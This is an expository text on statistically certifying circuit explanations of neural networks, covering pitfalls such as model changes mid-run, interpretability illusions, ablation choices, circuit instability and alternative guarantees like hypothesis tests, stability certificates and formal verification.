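Suppose the first 1,000 tests use one version of a network, on which an explanation has a fidelity of 0.97. Someone then retrains the network, which lowers the fidelity to 0.85, and the researcher adds 200 more tests to the same run. The average over all 1,200 tests is about 0.95. A normal mixture tuned to 1,000 tests has a half-width of 0.044 after 1,200 tests, so the lower end of the interval is 0.906. The researcher then certifies a fidelity of at least 0.90 for the retrained network, although its true fidelity is 0.85.

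Changing the metric or the prompts midway also invalidates the certificate. The Hoeffding interval still covers the average of the expected scores so far, but that average now mixes different targets. A plot of the average score in each block of 100 tests usually shows the change, and a log of the model version, code and prompt list shows it directly. The researcher should start a new sequence for the new target.

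The threshold can be chosen after seeing the results, but choosing the sequence or its tuning then breaks the guarantee. If a run stopped at test 1,740 and used a straight line tuned to 1,740 tests, the tuning may have been chosen afterwards. With an average of 0.94, that line certifies 0.907, which supports a claim of 0.90. A dated plan published before the first test removes the doubt. Without one, the reader can recompute the interval with error spending, which needs no tuning. The lower end is then 0.866, which is too low to support the claim.

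A subtler mistake is to certify a circuit on the prompts used to find it. The search biases the scores on those prompts upwards, just as picking the best of many candidates does. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that one such search overfits when its training prompts contain only a few names, so they evaluated its results on prompts with different names, objects, places and sentence templates. The warning signs are prompts shared between discovery and certification, and a score that drops on new prompts. The remedy is to draw fresh prompts for the certificate or to limit the claim to the discovery prompts.

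Researchers can also lose tests to technical faults, such as a run that exhausts the memory or returns an undefined number. If 3% of tests fail and all of them would have scored 0, a mean of 0.92 among the rest corresponds to a true mean of 0.892. Researchers can detect missing scores by comparing the number of tests started with the number scored. Scoring every failed test as 0 keeps a certified minimum valid, whatever the missing scores would have been.

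Discarding whole evaluations is worse. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a false certificate, five attempts have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Gaps in the list of random seeds may reveal the discarded attempts. Evaluators rarely have a reason to restart instead of continuing the old run, but if they must, they can assign successive attempts error probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on.

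Asiaee's reporting checklist covers the two distributions, the score, a confidence sequence, the settings of any adaptive sampling, and either a correction for multiple comparisons or a warning that there is none. A researcher can report all of this and still have changed the model or dropped tests. A certificate should therefore include a log with one line for every test started.

### What an empty intersection means

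The running intersection, which keeps only the values that lie in every interval so far, can reveal some of these breaches. If it becomes empty, either something was wrong with the run or coverage failed by chance, which has a probability of at most δ. The researcher should stop, check the log for a change, and issue no certificate from that run.

But the intersection can take a long time to become empty. In the example of the retrained network, the interval at test 1,000 runs from 0.922 to 1. If the researcher is aiming for 0.95 and keeps testing, the intersection becomes empty only after about 1,800 tests on the new network. If retraining had lowered the fidelity to 0.90 instead of 0.85, it would take about 10,000 tests. A drop to 0.93 would probably never make it empty, because 0.93 is inside the interval from the first 1,000 tests.

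Until then, the intersection is misleading because its lower end stays at 0.922, a limit set by the old network's scores, while the new network's true fidelity is 0.85. Block averages detect such a change much sooner.

### Rare failures and other distributions

A valid certificate applies only to average fidelity. An explanation with a fidelity of 0.99 can still fail completely on 1% of cases, and those cases may have something in common, such as an unusual way of writing a 7.

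The average does limit how badly an explanation can fail on a large group. If the overall fidelity is F and a group makes up a share s of the declared distribution, the fidelity within the group is at least

1 − (1 − F)/s

A certificate that average fidelity is at least 0.90 implies an average of at least 0.80 for a group that makes up half of the cases, and at least 0.50 for one that makes up a fifth. For a group that makes up a tenth or less, the lower bound is 0. A researcher who cares about a small group has to sample it separately and give it its own confidence sequence and share of δ.

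A mean recovery of at least 0.97 guarantees only that no more than 15% of tests have a recovery below 0.80. The researcher can also score each test 1 if its recovery is at least 0.80 and 0 otherwise. The target mean is then the share of tests that reach 0.80, and any of the sequences can certify it.

Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating circuits in the worst case as well as on average. They warn that when a circuit's scores vary widely, a good average may come partly from very high scores offsetting very low ones. Clipping the scores prevents this, but random testing can't establish the worst case. A failure that affects one case in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 random tests.

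The certificate also covers only the declared distributions. If the distribution of inputs and interventions in practice is at total variation distance d from the declared one, the fidelity differs by at most d. A certificate for 0.90 therefore guarantees at least 0.85 under any distribution within 0.05 of the declared one. Realistic changes are often much larger. In the digit network, the distance between swapping each of 256 units with probability 0.1 and swapping each with probability 0.5 is almost 1. The bound then allows almost any change in fidelity, and the measured fidelity fell from 0.990 to 0.689.

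### Estimation and identification

Asiaee distinguishes estimation, which concerns how close the average score is to the target mean, from identification, which concerns whether the explanation captures the causal structure of interest. More tests improve the estimate, but more tests of the same kind may not help with identification at all. A confidence sequence deals only with estimation, so the identification problem could remain unsolved even if the target mean were known exactly.

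Makelov and colleagues, for example, constructed a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which is x. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

Suppose a researcher claims that the signal travels along the direction that combines the first two units equally. To test this, they run the network on 2 and replace only the hidden values' component along this direction with the one from a run on 6. The hidden values change from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, as the claim predicts. The prediction holds for every pair of inputs, so the fidelity is 1, and error spending certifies 0.90 after 889 tests, as it would for the claim about the third unit.

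The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch works by transferring half of that difference to the second unit, which can affect the output but normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the suspect direction play the role of the third unit. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

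They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The correct completion depends on whether the repeated name comes first or second. They used optimisation to find a direction that seems to carry this information in one of the model's MLP layers, which process each word position separately. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the wrong name had the higher logit on average, which was the aim of the patch.

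| What the patch replaces | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction cannot influence the output, so removing it should make no difference if the direction is genuine. But removing it eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, the three figures are similar, which suggests that the direction there is real. The disconnected part there is only an approximation, based on the three attention heads that matter most for the task. The researchers could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

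A stricter score would have exposed the illusion in this case, since the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. But the illusion can also occur under stricter scores. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, similar patches did change factual answers, for instance making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part eliminated this effect too. A researcher who certifies a patch along a direction should therefore certify it again with the disconnected part removed.

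### How the choice of ablation defines the circuit

Miller and colleagues argue that the sensitivity of circuit scores to the ablation method is more than a simple measurement problem with one correct method that researchers have yet to agree on. They list six choices in an ablation experiment, including what to overwrite and with what values, and show that no two of seven earlier studies made all six the same way.

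One test of whether a set of choices is right uses tiny transformers compiled from a known algorithm, so their true mechanism is known. One of these models computes the proportion of characters so far that are an x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Whether the circuit needs this connection depends on how it is overwritten, because values from another input change nothing but zeros destroy the position information.

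Both answers are correct, but to different questions. The researcher decides whether working out the positions is part of the task. An earlier study judged three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms searched by swapping in values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues compared the algorithms with the circuit that matches their search method, all three recovered it perfectly.

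What a certificate shows also depends on the direction of the patch. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring a circuit's activations in a corrupted run lets information from the clean prompt flow through connections outside the circuit, while ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run does not. The recoveries that Asiaee certified in GPT-2 Small come from restoring heads, so they show that the heads can bring back the behaviour together with the rest of the model, but not that the heads would be enough alone.

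### Different circuits with similar scores

A certificate applies to one fixed circuit, whatever procedure produced it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuit depends on the data. They drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement and ran the whole circuit search on each, for three tasks and three language models. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

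The index averaged 0.561, and the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on an average of 44% of prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts had less effect, with an average index of 0.799 and disagreement of 15%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8.

These averages mix good circuits with bad ones, and bad circuits can be expected to differ, so a comparison of search settings on a single task is more informative. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must complete a sentence with a year later than the one mentioned. One setting produced a circuit with 28 connections that disagrees with the model on 19% of prompts, and another produced a circuit with 10 connections that disagrees on 20%. The index between them is 0.086, which means that they share three connections. The difference in size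 explains part of this, since the index could not exceed 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one, but seven of the smaller circuit's ten connections are missing from the larger one.

A certificate could hardly distinguish these two circuits. But neither has high enough fidelity to be certified at 0.90, so the example doesn't show that circuits this different exist at high fidelity. Méloux and colleagues note that unstable results would be expected if the data cannot single out one circuit even with unlimited samples, but that noise in the search could also cause them.

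They also computed the effects of single connections exactly. The standard deviation of these effects across prompts was often close to half the mean, and it rose above the mean with the approximate method that many searches use. Part of the instability therefore comes from real differences between prompts, which a better search algorithm would not remove.

### Three other guarantees

Researchers have developed other formal guarantees for circuits, and each answers a different question.

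| Guarantee | Question | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence sequence | Does the average score reach the threshold? | The declared distributions |
| Hypothesis tests | Is there evidence that the circuit falls short of an ideal one? | The task's prompt distribution |
| Stability certificate | Would the search still find this component after small changes to its data? | All datasets within a few edits |
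| Formal verification | Do the circuit and the network stay close on every input? | A continuous region around chosen inputs |

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. In the independence test, the researcher removes the circuit, and the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test checks for unnecessary connections by comparing the effect of removing a connection from the circuit with the effect of removing one from a random path that the researcher has added and that presumably does nothing.

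Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed only minimality, and two, including the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John sentences, passed none. The GPT-2 circuit's failure doesn't contradict Asiaee's certificates for the same task, because a circuit can have high recovery without being equivalent to the model, independent of the rest, or minimal. The whole network would get a perfect fidelity score as an explanation of itself, so a researcher who wants a small explanation also needs a test for unnecessary parts.

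The burden of proof also differs. These tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it, so a poor circuit can pass if there are few prompts. A certificate requires evidence of the circuit's fidelity, so a researcher with few tests cannot issue one.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the instability of the search. They run a search algorithm many times, each time deleting every example from the dataset with probability p, and keep the components that appear in more than a share τ of the runs. The guarantee covers fewer than r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and

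r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so the guarantee covers up to four changes. A changed example has no effect on a run that deletes it. A run deletes all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the changes can alter the outcome of at most about 34% of runs. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs will therefore still appear in more than 60%, which is a majority.

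The drawback is that each run of the search uses only about a tenth of the examples. With p = 0.5, r is at most 1, and the guarantee covers no changes. In experiments on image classifiers, Anani and colleagues report that their circuits were up to 91% more accurate than ordinary ones and up to 45% smaller. These results are empirical. The guarantee covers only stability, so a search that returned the same useless circuit for every dataset would satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the search settings, which produced the two very different circuits in Méloux and colleagues' comparison.

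Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) connect a network and its circuit to a shared input and use verification software to check whether any input in a region makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. A region might be all images within a small distance of some chosen images. A variant checks every value the ablated activations could take as the input varies over a region, instead of values sampled from other prompts.

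A successful proof rules out any exception in the region, with no error probability δ. Hadad and colleagues report that tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by sampling. A confidence sequence could miss such failures if they are rare under the declared distribution. But a proof about the neighbourhood of 100 images gives no assurance about the next image from the same source, whereas a confidence sequence gives that assurance on average. Verification is also computationally demanding, and Hadad and colleagues' experiments use standard vision models from verification research, not language models.

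Even a proof of fidelity on every possible input would leave the identification problem open. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two binary inputs and six components. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1, and this output always equals the second input. One component reproduces the output alone by copying the second input. Two other components reproduce it together, because one copies the first input and the other outputs 1 when the inputs differ. These two circuits share no components, and both have a fidelity of exactly 1 on all four possible inputs.
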